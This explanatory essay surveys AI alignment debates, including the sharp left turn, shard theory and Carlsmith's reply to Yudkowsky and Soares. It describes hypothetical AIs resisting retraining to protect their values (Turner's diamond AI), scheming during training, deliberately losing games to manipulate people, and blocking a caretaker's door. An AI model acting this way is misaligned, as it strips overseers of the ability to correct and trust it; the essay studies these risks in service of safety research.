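In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could become very capable without becoming dangerous. Ngo suggested that an AI might understand the world much better than people do but be much less inclined to pursue goals in it. He pointed out that humans evolved while acting in the world to survive, whereas trainers can reward an AI for answering questions.

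Yudkowsky replied with an analogy. An AI that learns to drive red cars very well will be very close to driving blue ones too, whether or not anyone wants it to, because the tasks have so much in common. He thinks proving theorems, making stone tools and manipulating people also have more in common than most people realize. An AI that becomes good enough at one of them by learning what he calls deep problem-solving patterns may therefore be close to being good at the others.

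Yudkowsky thought GPT-3, then a leading language model, worked mostly by combining a huge number of memorized shallow patterns. He and Ngo agreed that a rough test for shallowness is whether the system fails on an example slightly unlike its training. For instance, a model might have learned to predict 27 × 18 but not the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. Yudkowsky wanted to say that he wouldn't be surprised to see this failure in GPT-4, but he admitted that Codex, a model for writing programs, had shown the two abilities to be quite close together.

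Depth in this sense means how widely a pattern applies, so a shallow system can still search. Yudkowsky allowed that such a system might prove the ABC conjecture, a very hard problem about adding and multiplying whole numbers. It would memorize many shallow patterns of proof while practising against itself, and succeed through "sheer width of memory and sheer depth of search". He wasn't sure this would work, but he could imagine it as a way to get the proof without building something that would take over the world.

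Yudkowsky also thought an animal could pursue results without much obvious search. When a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments may happen all over its brain. The cat later uses the adjusted patterns without comparing anything, and they help it catch mice because earlier attempts shaped them, a process called precomputation. Yudkowsky called the cat a "baby consequentialist" and said that people have spaceships and cats don't partly because people do more explicit searching.

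Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky would count a footballer dribbling a ball as searching, since she only adjusts as she goes. Yudkowsky answered that the danger doesn't come from the details of the search. He described a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind and considers no options, but it would still be dangerous because some ways of making more paperclips involve killing people.

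Yudkowsky's "search" is therefore closer to Wentworth's general-purpose search than to search in the strict sense. This makes his argument harder to rebut by showing that a network uses heuristics, but it also makes the argument rely more on the assumption that the network will be good at bringing about results in the world. Ngo thought an AI could have a little of this ability without having a lot. For example, an AI might run experiments well for a few days and then forget what it was doing, because nothing in its training rewarded a long memory. Yudkowsky agreed that such limits could make an AI less dangerous, but warned that they might not last. He recalled a language model that had trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or pieces of text, but could handle about 4,000.

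### Where the danger would begin

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the forum writer Raemon tries to explain Yudkowsky's view through a fictionalized version of a real conversation with John Wentworth. They imagine a list of every plan that would cure cancer. Most plans likely to work involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources conflict with what people value. Finding a good plan is therefore the hard part, even for an AI that only writes plans for people to read. Someone could inspect each plan before using it, but might have to read a great many to find a safe one, and might not recognize it.

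Ngo replied by swapping "cure cancer" for other tasks, from winning at chess to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same form each time, but it clearly fails for chess and may well work for taking over the galaxy. The question is what makes curing cancer more like taking over the galaxy than like playing chess. A commenter suggested that tasks are more dangerous when they are harder and less isolated from the real world. Ngo found this sensible but said it didn't explain where to draw the line. The danger might begin with AIs that can do tasks half as hard as curing cancer, or only with those that can do tasks ten times as hard.

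Ngo argues that nobody needs a powerful AI with strong goals to win at chess, so people may also be able to do some important science with AIs that are much worse at taking over the world than at research. He doesn't claim that an AI with strong goals would be safe at chess, since a powerful enough one might drug its opponent.

In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen argues that a usefully superhuman AI must choose its actions based on where they lead, since that is the only way to overcome new obstacles. He used to think that people could safely use language models because they didn't seem to choose actions this way. He still thinks this was mostly right about those models, but not about superhuman ones. "The only way" is probably too strong. Chapman's block-stacking program predicted nothing, yet it overcame obstacles nobody had listed. But it could always recover by putting a block on the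 table. Gillen's claim is more plausible for tasks such as surgery, where a wrong move can make the goal impossible to reach.

### Theorem-proving and AI mathematics

Mathematics is a useful test because Ngo and Yudkowsky both discussed it before AI was good at it. Yudkowsky said human mathematics has a lot to do with goals, since people prove small theorems on the way to bigger ones. An AI mathematician built from something like GPT-3 would need an outer framework like AlphaZero's to direct its search. But this framework might not have to reflect on itself, so the whole system could be superhuman at formal proofs without pursuing goals in the world.

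Several later systems resemble this. Byrnes describes how AI can search for plausible proofs and check them with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, and gives AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover as examples. An AI can keep improving in this way because Lean can reliably check each new proof. Chess programs have the same advantage, since the rules determine the result of every game.

Other AIs learned mathematics as part of broader training in written reasoning. Byrnes thinks OpenAI probably trained its reasoning model o1 partly on problems with known answers, hoping that its reasoning would carry over to other problems. The model improved on new problems in science and mathematics, although Byrnes had heard that such models got slightly worse at poetry. If that is right, the training taught something that also helped with new problems, as Yudkowsky would expect, but didn't make the models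 better at everything.

A striking proof by an AI in 2026 can't settle the dispute by itself, however famous the problem, because Yudkowsky had already allowed that a shallow mind might produce one, and Ngo had already expected an AI to become far better than people at proving theorems. How the AI found the proof and what else it can do matter more. A proof from a program that only handles formal statements supports Ngo's hope that mathematical ability can come without the ability to take over the world. The same proof supports that hope much less if it comes from a general model that also writes software, plans experiments and persuades people.

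Yudkowsky expected science to be more dangerous than mathematics for a similar reason. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and find experiments whose results would depend on which hypothesis is true. An AI that can do this is already looking for actions with particular consequences.

### Searching a game and searching the world

In a later conversation, the blogger Scott Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed how much depends on what an AI can plan about. Alexander asked whether an AI trained to play Minecraft through rewards for things like finding diamonds and slaying dragons would single-mindedly pursue the next reward, or have many separate drives, such as wanting food and good tools.

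Yudkowsky said the answer depended on whether the AI could only play Minecraft or had general intelligence. He expected a Minecraft-only AI to combine a tree search with networks that suggest moves and rate positions. It might have strange blind spots, but training would remove the ones that hurt its score, as long as people used it in the game it had trained on.

Yudkowsky thought people might even be able to train a general AI safely this way, up to about human level, if the real task matched training exactly, the AI couldn't harm anyone during training, and its score captured everything people wanted. He doesn't believe that any task that could protect the world from other AIs meets these requirements. His worry about general AI is therefore largely about what it does once its situation differs from training.

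He considers AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, more consequentialist than people are most of the time, because its play depends so much on tree search. Yet AlphaGo worries him far less than a general AI would, because it plans only about stones on a board. He would be alarmed if, without being trained to, it began losing games on purpose so that people would play more often and it could win more games in total. To do that, it would have to predict people's behavior in addition to moves on the board.

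A very strong search is therefore not enough for a sharp left turn. Yudkowsky's example of a blender suggests that visible search isn't necessary either. A blender may be very good at blending apples, but nobody would say it has that goal. If it spat out oranges, climbed off the counter, broke into the fruit drawer and blended the apples there, and did much the same in several houses, Yudkowsky would conclude that it probably was in some way pursuing blended apples, because it kept reaching the same result from different starting points. This is evidence about what the blender can bring about, and a very good set of learned rules could in principle produce the same behaviour.

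### Evolution and the growth of knowledge

Soares's argument also relies on a sudden change, and his main example is the rise of humans. Quintin Pope, whose objections Byrnes reviews, argued in 2023 that this change happened for reasons that don't apply to AI. Animals learn a great deal, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. When humans began to pass on much more of what they knew, knowledge could build up far faster than evolution could change their genes. AI developers already train their models on what people have written, so Pope sees no comparable body of lost learning that AI could suddenly start to use.

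Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope's explanation leaves out much of how knowledge grows. People have to come up with ideas, keep the good ones, and build further ideas on those. Byrnes imagines locking some mathematicians in a building for a month with only pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new information, because they can often tell whether an idea makes sense. Humans have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago.

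Coming up with ideas and keeping the good ones is a kind of search, but it can take place over centuries and doesn't require anyone to compare plans for reaching a goal. Byrnes says that natural selection also produces variations, keeps the ones that work and builds on them. It does this without predicting anything. A group of AIs that recombined what they knew, tested the results and kept what worked could therefore go far beyond their training, even if none of them contained a distinct planner. They would probably progress much faster if they could judge which experiments were worth doing.

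To show why this might undo alignment, Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer, Ev, who makes humans that do well in Africa 100,000 years ago. She gives them a taste for sugar, a dislike of injury and an urge to explore. When she comes back today, she finds people drinking cola, taking drugs to reduce their hunger and exploring imaginary worlds on a screen. She never managed to make them want to pass on their genes for its own sake, which mattered much less before they could change their surroundings so much. Byrnes thinks AI developers could be surprised in the same way, because an AI that invents new technology also creates choices its trainers never tested.

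Pope and Beren Millidge argue that alignment should generalize further than capabilities, since it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. An AI could learn to reject something long before anyone can do it, and ask people when it isn't sure. Byrnes accepts that this would help if the AI's wish to be helpful were robust, but he doubts that it would stay robust as the AI repeatedly changed how it thinks about the world.

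He also admits that Ev is a poor comparison in one respect, because she left humans alone for 100,000 years, whereas people can supervise an AI and look inside it. Pope's side has a strong case as long as people check each important new idea before the AI builds on it. Checking gets harder as the AI produces ideas faster than people can understand them, whether it finds them by search or by recombination.

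### Going wrong without search

Barnett (2020), in *Malign generalization without internal search*, argues that a capable agent can pursue the wrong result without searching for ways to achieve a goal. Suppose a program learns to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad that is always red. It may learn to fire its thrusters according to where the red ground is. If the pad is later white and sits next to some red rocks, the program may land perfectly on the rocks.

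Barnett thinks a much more capable agent could work in a similar way, with many heuristics and a rule that picks one for each situation. Some of the heuristics might contain a search, for instance for the fastest route to a city. But the search would only be a tool, and the fault would lie in the rule that decided when to use it. A commenter gives the example of ants, whose simple rules usually work well for the colony but can trap them in a "death spiral", where they keep walking in a circle.

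This is a good objection to the view that an AI without search can't do skilful harm. It is weaker support for the sharp left turn, because the spacecraft program doesn't resist correction. Its trainers can show it some white pads, and it won't hide its mistake from them. A more capable agent could mislead people by accident, for example if a habit of reassuring nervous customers carried over to safety inspectors. But such an agent would have to go wrong in many separate ways before it resisted every attempt to fix it. An AI that chose its actions by their results might resist them all for the single reason that they were in its way.

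### What follows for scheming

The sharp left turn doesn't require a schemer in Carlsmith's sense, meaning an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. An AI might follow its restraints throughout training without any hidden plan and get around them only after its abilities have grown.

Scheming depends more on the distinction between search and recombination. A schemer has to connect good behaviour now with power much later. It is unlikely to have learned this connection from rewards, since training would ordinarily end long before it gained the power, so it would probably have to predict what would happen after training. If a network could never make such predictions and act on them, that would be strong evidence against scheming, although the network might still lose its restraints in the ways Barnett describes.

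A cruder kind of two-faced behaviour doesn't require such a prediction. Alexander asked Yudkowsky about a young child whose parents punish her for stealing cookies. She might learn never to steal, or just not to steal when she'll get caught. If she is bad at telling when that will happen, only the first rule will keep her out of trouble, and she may keep it as an adult. Yudkowsky replied that children have inborn tendencies that help them learn morals, and that AI training wouldn't reproduce these. An AI that learned only to avoid getting caught would look honest under supervision. But if it relied on simple signs of supervision, its trainers could expose it by removing those signs while still watching.

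### Whether restraints hold as abilities grow

The sharp-left-turn argument is hard to test on existing models because both sides expect restraints to work reasonably well before the turn. Soares said in advance that he wouldn't be reassured by a model that answered moral questions well. He admits that, if he is right, sceptics may see little to change their minds until it is too late.

Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that publicly available models couldn't yet judge their own ideas and keep building on them to any great degree. He thought their good behaviour was therefore weak evidence of what would happen once they could. One reader replied that language models are remarkably good at understanding what people mean, and that each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last. The reader concluded that methods that keep one model behaving well should mostly work on the next, and that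 developers can fix problems as they arise. Byrnes answered that an AI could greatly extend its abilities by learning on its own, without anyone making it bigger, just as humans did without bigger brains.

His description applies to the models of early 2025, and he thought even then that unreleased ones might be further along. As models learn to find things out and build on them without help, their behaviour becomes better evidence for or against his view. The most useful experiments would be to teach a model a restraint in a few settings, let it acquire new abilities elsewhere, and test whether it still keeps to the restraint when breaking it would help.

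The 2025 work on Leela offers a little evidence from chess. In the forgotten puzzles, a habit of safe play seems to override a correct look-ahead, the reverse of what Soares predicts for restraints. But Leela can't notice the habit or look for a way around it.

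## How accounts of values as learned heuristics reply

Leela's preference for safe play is a learned rule that affects its moves only in some positions. According to shard theory, which the AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed, people's values consist of such learned influences, and a trained AI's values will too. If that is right, an AI that gets better at planning might use its plans to serve its existing values. Thane Ruthenis accepts most of the theory but expects a good planner to rework those values, perhaps beyond recognition.

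### What a shard is

Shard theory treats reward mainly as something that changes an agent, whether or not the agent wants it. When a reward arrives, training strengthens whatever computation led to it. After many rewards, the agent has a collection of shards that each influence its decisions in certain contexts. Turner calls these influences the agent's values. On his account, a boy values doing well at school if, in a range of situations, such influences favour actions and plans that lead to learning and good grades.

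Turner's main example is a person who values candy. One small part of her candy shard makes her grab candy when it is in front of her. Another makes her mouth water if she hears the word "candy" while she is a little hungry. A third makes her plan how to get some if she is very hungry and candy seems obtainable. Thousands of such parts may have built up over a lifetime of rewards.

She would still value candy if she lost the part that makes her mouth water. Swapping her concept of candy for that of a flower would do more damage, since she might then eat flowers when hungry. Turner concludes that to last, a value needs only roughly the right concept and enough influence in the situations that actually come up.

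### How a shard uses a planner

Turner's account allows for planning, since part of the candy shard hands a goal to a planner. He has also sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It starts with a plan to do nothing, and its world model predicts how many diamonds that would produce. It then generates five changes to the plan, accepts the first one predicted to produce more diamonds, and repeats until it can't find an improvement. If the current plan would yield 3 diamonds and the five changes would yield 2, 3, 4, 9 and 1, the program takes the change that yields 4.

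This is search in the strict sense, although it may miss the best plan. Turner says a real agent would be less orderly, thinking and learning at the same time.

He does deny that the agent looks for whatever plan gets the highest possible score from its values. He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. If that child becomes clever enough, he may find that the surest way to a high rating is to fool her. The other child cares about working hard, so a plan for fooling his mother doesn't attract him, because it wouldn't get any work done.

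The danger for the first child is an extreme case of the optimizer's curse. Anyone who picks the option they rate highest tends to pick one they have overrated, and the problem gets worse with more options. A researcher choosing among three projects may misjudge one because she was in a bad mood, but this is seldom disastrous. A planner that considered every conceivable plan would be far more likely to find one that its rating system badly overrates. Turner thinks an agent that can predict the effects of its own thinking will avoid such a search, because acting on an overrated plan would leave it with fewer diamonds.

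This answer is reasonable, but Turner's program still contains a part that rates plans. How well it avoids the curse depends on how widely it searches and whether it can predict which lines of thought would mislead it.

### An AI that makes diamonds

Turner applies the theory in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a story about how simple training could produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and the story counts as a success even though the AI kills everyone. It goes roughly as follows:

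1. A network learns about the world, including what diamonds are, by predicting data and imitating people.
2. Trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other objects. It doesn't yet understand training well enough to fake its responses.
3. They give it harder tasks, such as mazes and chess, with a diamond at the end of each. The diamond shard contributes to every reward, so it keeps getting stronger.
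4. The AI learns that further training could change its values. It avoids plans that would make it care less about diamonds, because it predicts that they would lead to fewer diamonds.
5. Its shards settle their remaining conflicts in what Turner calls a values handshake.

During training, the AI also chooses between two diamonds for certain and a 50 percent chance of five. The trainers reward the gamble, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so that the AI will try harder to get larger numbers of diamonds. Simple cues gradually become parts of longer computations. In one of Turner's examples, a cue about a nearby person's mood starts a search four steps deep for ways to please that person.

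The handshake deals with cases where one shard interferes with another. Suppose the AI goes to look at some nearby diamonds and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more somewhere else. It could have acquired the 100 first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards, so both shards gain if the AI becomes more consistent. In Turner's story, the AI ends up with a stable utility function, meaning a fixed way of scoring outcomes.

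This seems to bring back the single objective, and Turner does expect many agents with shards to end up this way. But he thinks of a utility function as a measure the agent makes for its own use, such as deciding how much ice cream to give up for a diamond. The function needn't be simple, and the agent needn't search all possible plans for the one that scores highest.

Critics say the theory doesn't explain well how the rules it begins with, such as "if a diamond is near, approach it", become the shards it later describes, which negotiate almost like rational agents. This criticism is fair. Turner's story gives a plausible order of events, but he says he invented many of the details and expects a lot of them to be wrong.

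### Soares's objection

Soares doubts that training centred on diamonds would produce a general intelligence. He expects a fairly stupid robot that heads for diamonds. If the trainers add tasks that require real thought, they will also reward things like understanding the world and using memory efficiently, and the AI may come to pursue these for their own sake. Its interest in diamonds may also split into interests in glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, and being close to diamonds.

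Turner answers that the mazes and chess games already require thought. He adds that an AI could surpass the people it imitated by rearranging what it had learned from them. He notes that simple formulas often beat human experts, apparently because experts are good at spotting what matters but bad at weighing it. An AI could adopt the experts' routines and learn from rewards when to use each one. This argument relies on recombination, and it explains how an AI could beat its teachers at familiar kinds of task better than it explains how the AI could handle new ones.

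He agrees that the diamond shard might not form properly, but he considers this a research problem. He also asks why the AI would care about glittering things *instead of* diamonds rather than in addition to them.

Soares's strongest point is about what happens when the AI reflects on its values. Most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some of them might still drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, such a person could decide to care more about people she can't see, or dismiss her reluctance to kill at close range as squeamishness. Reflection can also favor the weaker feeling, as when someone greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it, and decides to heed the unease.

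Turner replies that an AI governed mainly by its diamond shard would not adopt values that lead to fewer diamonds. He thinks people give up mocking their rivals because it conflicts directly with their other values, such as kindness. Interests in diamonds and staples compete only for materials and energy, so an AI could divide its resources between them.

Turner's reply works if the diamond shard is in charge when reflection begins, but Soares doubts that it will be. One reader suggested that the shards most connected with thinking, such as an interest in science or in gaining power, would have the advantage, and that the others would seem like urges to be managed, as a craving for ice cream does to a dieter. Turner's list of open questions includes how to keep other shards from removing the diamond shard.

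Soares and Turner also disagree about the purpose of the diamond exercise. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posed the problem of building an AI that definitely maximizes diamonds because they hoped to learn how to aim a mind at any chosen target. Soares says that building an AI that only makes a fair number of diamonds doesn't show researchers how to do that. Turner never claimed to have solved the original problem and thinks it was the wrong one to choose.

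### A search that studies its own heuristics

Ruthenis sets out a rival account in *Value Formation*. It begins with an agent that has a shared world model M and many heuristics. Each heuristic h looks at part of the model and recommends some actions:

h: Mₛ → Aₛ

The subscript s means that the heuristic deals with only some of the facts and some of the actions. Suppose the heuristics together earn half of the possible reward, and the environment is too complicated for fixed rules to do much better. Training or evolution then builds a general-purpose search, which we can write as

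search: (M, targets) → A

The search algorithm takes the whole world model and a list of target values for some facts in it, such as "lit" for a lamp, and returns the actions that would bring those facts as close to their targets as possible. Ruthenis thinks the algorithm is fairly simple and roughly the same for every goal and every world model.

The search can use the facts in the world model but not the knowledge built into the heuristics, because a heuristic is only a tendency to act. If training aimed the search directly at reward, the agent could no longer use much of what it had learned. Ruthenis argues that training wouldn't make that change, because it makes only small, immediate improvements. So at first the heuristics direct the search. Pain can give the search a problem to solve, fear can steer it away from certain plans, and a reflex can override its answer, as when someone staggers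 back from a sudden threat.

Later, the agent begins to use search to work out what its heuristics are for. Suppose a camper wakes at night to crunching sounds and is instantly alert, without knowing why. If an animal then attacks, she can work out that the alarm was useful because it serves to prevent ambushes. She can now plan against ambushes, for instance by not camping beside a noisy waterfall. She can also teach her child to listen for such sounds, and watch for moving grass, which didn't trigger the original alarm.

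The search treats the goals it uncovers as clues to more general goals. One of Ruthenis's examples is a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. He decides that he really values high status, and would then happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. Once the agent has merged several goals into a broader one, it stops caring about the originals for their own sake. Ruthenis calls this process value compilation.

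Some goals can't be merged because they are unrelated, such as a taste for certain fruits and an opinion about commas. Others conflict, and the agent may have to break one into the goals behind it. A smoker who wants to be healthy might find that he smokes to relax and to feel cool, then look for another way to do both.

The order of someone's experiences can affect which values she settles on. Someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them may decide that she likes spiders. If she then moves to a country full of them and is terrified, she may conclude that she likes them only from a distance. If she had grown up there, she might have decided that spiders are interesting but not for her. Ruthenis thinks this matters less for an AI whose internal values stay fixed after training, since the AI could undo a bad merger of values and start again. In people, a merged value can become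 a new habit and crowd out the old ones.

### Four reasons to merge values

Ruthenis gives four reasons to expect a capable agent to merge its many contextual goals into one. The search does this merging at run time, so these are mostly reasons why merging would help an agent that can already plan.

An agent whose goals change from moment to moment may work against itself. Suppose a woman pays 10 pence each morning to swap her coffee for tea and 10 pence each afternoon to swap it back. If she drinks nothing until evening, she has paid 20 pence to end up with the cup she started with. But if she drinks some after each swap, she has bought what she wanted at the time. Values that depend on context are therefore not always inconsistent. When they are inconsistent, the remedy is to decide how much of one thing to give up for another, which an agent can do while still caring about many things.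 A defender of shard theory made a similar objection in the comments on the post, and Ruthenis replied that the unified goal could have many separate terms.

Merging heuristics into a unified goal might also save time, since an agent that consciously worked through a long list of heuristics and resolved every conflict could die before it finished. But a neural network can apply many heuristics at once, and planning from an abstract goal takes time too. Ruthenis partly accepts this and suggests that a practical advanced mind might have quick heuristics suited to its present surroundings, with a unified goal governing them in new situations and over the long term.

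Ruthenis's third reason suggests that training might directly reward the search when it combines the heuristics, since only the whole collection is a good guide to what earns reward. The defender of shard theory distrusted inferring what a trained agent will be like from what would score well. Ruthenis admits that training wouldn't necessarily find a mind just because that mind would do well. In Leela, a habit can still override a correct look-ahead after a great deal of training, though Leela is a much narrower system than the ones he has in mind.

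The best reason for an agent to have a single goal is that broad goals work in more situations than narrow habits do. Someone who wants everyone to get what they prefer could at least begin to work out how to act among aliens, while someone who has learned only the manners of one village would not know what to do. This is a good reason to form broader goals, but not to have only one. The defender of shard theory pointed out that people already have broad motives, such as getting home or making others happy, which should carry over to new places.

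Together, the four reasons make it likely that a capable agent will resolve its worst conflicts and generalize some of its habits. They give much weaker support to the idea that a single goal will replace all the others.

### Whether the engine comes apart from the skills

Another critic of Ruthenis questioned the idea of a separate search engine. The critic said that, in practice, effective search depends on chaining together pieces from a massive body of stored knowledge. Some of that knowledge is procedural, the kind Ruthenis thinks the search can't read.

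Ruthenis replied that the algorithm that draws on stored knowledge can be distinct and simple even if the knowledge is enormous. A librarian can follow the same short procedure for every request in a library of any size. He also accepted that a search uses many heuristics, provided that the world model contains them as explicit facts. Wentworth's shopper, for example, can know and say that a busy person should check her calendar first.

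The reply is harder to accept for skills that people can't put into words. An experienced doctor may plan a set of tests well because certain possibilities occur to her and others don't. She could hardly ever plan if she had to turn this knack into explicit facts first. If her planning can draw on the knack directly, the critic is right that the engine and the skills aren't cleanly separate. The parts of Leela that handle particular pieces fit the critic's description fairly well. But Leela plays only chess, so we can't learn from it whether a network that plans in many fields would use one engine for all of them.

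Ruthenis's preferred approach to alignment depends on whether goal-directed search is distinct from recombining skills. He would train an AI until the search appears, erase its heuristics, and point the search directly at human values or at a willingness to accept correction. He expects the AI to lose some knowledge and then rebuild it. If the critic is right, erasing the heuristics could also destroy much of the AI's ability to plan, and whatever it rebuilt might bring new values.

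### Whether values survive

Suppose trainers give an AI a fairly strong concern for people while it is still simple. Turner would expect the concern to last if it affects most of the AI's decisions by the time the AI can foresee changes to its own values. The AI would then protect the concern because it cares about people.

Ruthenis expects the AI to work out what its concern for people is for. It might decide that people are one example of something more abstract that it values. This could be intelligent life in general, or something that leads the AI to trade people away, as the vain man trades a car for a yacht. A small flaw in its values might also grow. If the AI cared about people but was indifferent to the loss of a thumb, and had a mild taste for cruelty, it might settle on removing people's thumbs.

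The defender of shard theory asked why a concern for people would ever support a plan in which people die. Ruthenis replied that the search's interpretation of a value eventually influences decisions more than the value's direct pull does, just as a camper who is sure that her forest has no predators will ignore her alarm at a crunching sound. The two accounts therefore make different predictions when an old value conflicts with the broader goal derived from it. Ruthenis predicts that the AI will usually follow the broader goal. In Turner's account, the old value can block the plan or prevent the AI from adopting the broader goal.

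Readers of Soares's objection used human fertility as evidence. One noted that evolution gave people an assortment of drives, including desires for sex and for their children's safety, and that most people still have children now that they are cleverer and more powerful. Another replied that richer and better-educated people tend to have fewer children, and that many spend their money on pets and other pleasures instead. These drives have kept people reproducing, but less reliably as people gained more ways to satisfy each drive separately.

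### Planning as a social habit

Turner and Ruthenis both think that planning grows out of simpler learned behaviour. A more radical view, from early 2023, is that human long-term planning is a set of habits people pick up from one another. A teenager applies to universities because that is what people like her do, and someone orders a cake a week ahead because he has learned that this is how to get one. These habits look goal-directed because people copy those who succeed, so useful habits have spread over many generations.

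Part of the argument is that rewards for long-term plans come too late for people to learn much from them. If the cake arrives a week after the order, it is hard to see how the brain could learn that ordering was right. The argument is also based on introspection and on the observation that strong desires often don't lead to long-term plans. Most people with a drug addiction, for instance, don't plan months ahead to get drugs. A 2026 addition to the argument concerns language models, which now pursue goals through complicated programming tasks. On this view, they learned to do so by imitating human ways of planning, and further training then strengthened the ways that worked.

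The view is encouraging for safety. If planning is a learned behaviour like any other, trainers can give feedback on the planning itself and worry less that a hidden planner will get around the restraints they added.

But people can also learn what an action leads to without learning from delayed rewards. For example, a customer can read that a bakery needs a week's notice and work out when to order. One reader described planning a move to Britain by choosing a suitable visa, working back from its requirements to a graduation date, estimating his chance of success, and writing the application for an official who would be following a checklist. The reply to him was that he knew and cared about such things for social reasons. That may be true, but he could still have made predictions or comparisons when he chose the visa.

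A learned routine can itself be a search, so socially learned planning could still be search in the strict sense. The view itself allows that people build something like general planning out of these habits, and that powerful AIs could still be dangerous.

### Motives that rule out actions

Carlsmith also has a reply that doesn't depend on where planning comes from. In an essay written shortly before he took a job at Anthropic, he criticizes a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training gives AIs a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence acting on these drives would create a future with almost nothing of value to people. Carlsmith thinks the drives may well be strange, and he accepts that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals to the extreme would probably be disastrous.

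But Carlsmith thinks safety requires an AI that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people, resist being switched off or seize power, rather than one with the right long-term goals. The AI's reluctance to take such actions can be imperfect, or work in strange ways, and still be strong enough in the situations it meets. He compares this to image-recognition programs, which make some mistakes no person would make but can be reliable enough to use.

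The lamp robot shows why this standard leaves more room for error. Suppose it values a lit lamp at 10 points. Blocking the caretaker's door raises its chance of success from 40 to 95 percent, a gain of 5.5 points. The robot will leave the door alone if its reluctance to block doors is worth more than 5.5 points, so the trainers don't need to get the number exactly right. If the robot valued the lamp at 20 points, the gain would be 11, and a reluctance of 6 would be too weak to stop it. Carlsmith would therefore prefer to avoid giving AIs strong long-term ambitions of their own. The robot might also be only slightly reluctant to carry out a plan its trainers never thought of, such as letting the air out of the caretaker's tyres.

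Carlsmith acknowledges this last problem, which alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. He accepts that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and that his reply doesn't deal with AIs that fake good behaviour during training. He is mainly hopeful about AIs that are capable enough to help with safety research but not vastly superhuman. He thinks relying on the strange motives of AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

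He sees some grounds for hope in how AIs learn. Evolution couldn't make early humans care about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Language models learn early in training what honesty and helpfulness are, so later training can build on those concepts. He also argues that anyone who treats an AI's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard should treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is easier. When he wrote the essay, he hadn't seen especially worrying cases of AIs going rogue in pursuit of truly strange goals, but he warned that this could change fast.

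### Which replies need the distinction

Ruthenis's argument requires search and learned skills to be different kinds of computation, but it also requires search to be a separate part of the agent that can't read the learned heuristics directly. If search could read the heuristics, it wouldn't need to reverse-engineer them, and if it weren't separate, no one could erase the heuristics and leave the search intact.

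The critic who says that search works by chaining stored knowledge needs the skills and the planner to be one system, at least in the sense that the planner can't work without the skills. Recombining skills and searching can still be different computations, because a search made entirely of skills still compares predicted results. The social view's hopeful consequence, that trainers can shape an AI's planning directly, similarly requires that no separate planner is at work behind the behaviour they can see.

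Turner's account doesn't depend on whether the two are distinct, because a shard could call on a dedicated planner or set off a chain of learned habits and be a value in either case. But his claim that values protect themselves does require the agent to predict how its values might change and to act on that prediction. A purely cue-driven agent couldn't do this unless training had happened to give it suitable cues. Soares's worry about reflection doesn't require a dedicated planner either, since a mind made of many learned heuristics can also settle its conflicts in unexpected ways.

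Carlsmith's reply depends least on how the AI chooses its actions. A robot might avoid blocking the caretaker's door because the sight of the caretaker stops it, or because it considers blocking the door and rejects the idea. In either case, Carlsmith cares about whether the robot also leaves the tyres alone.
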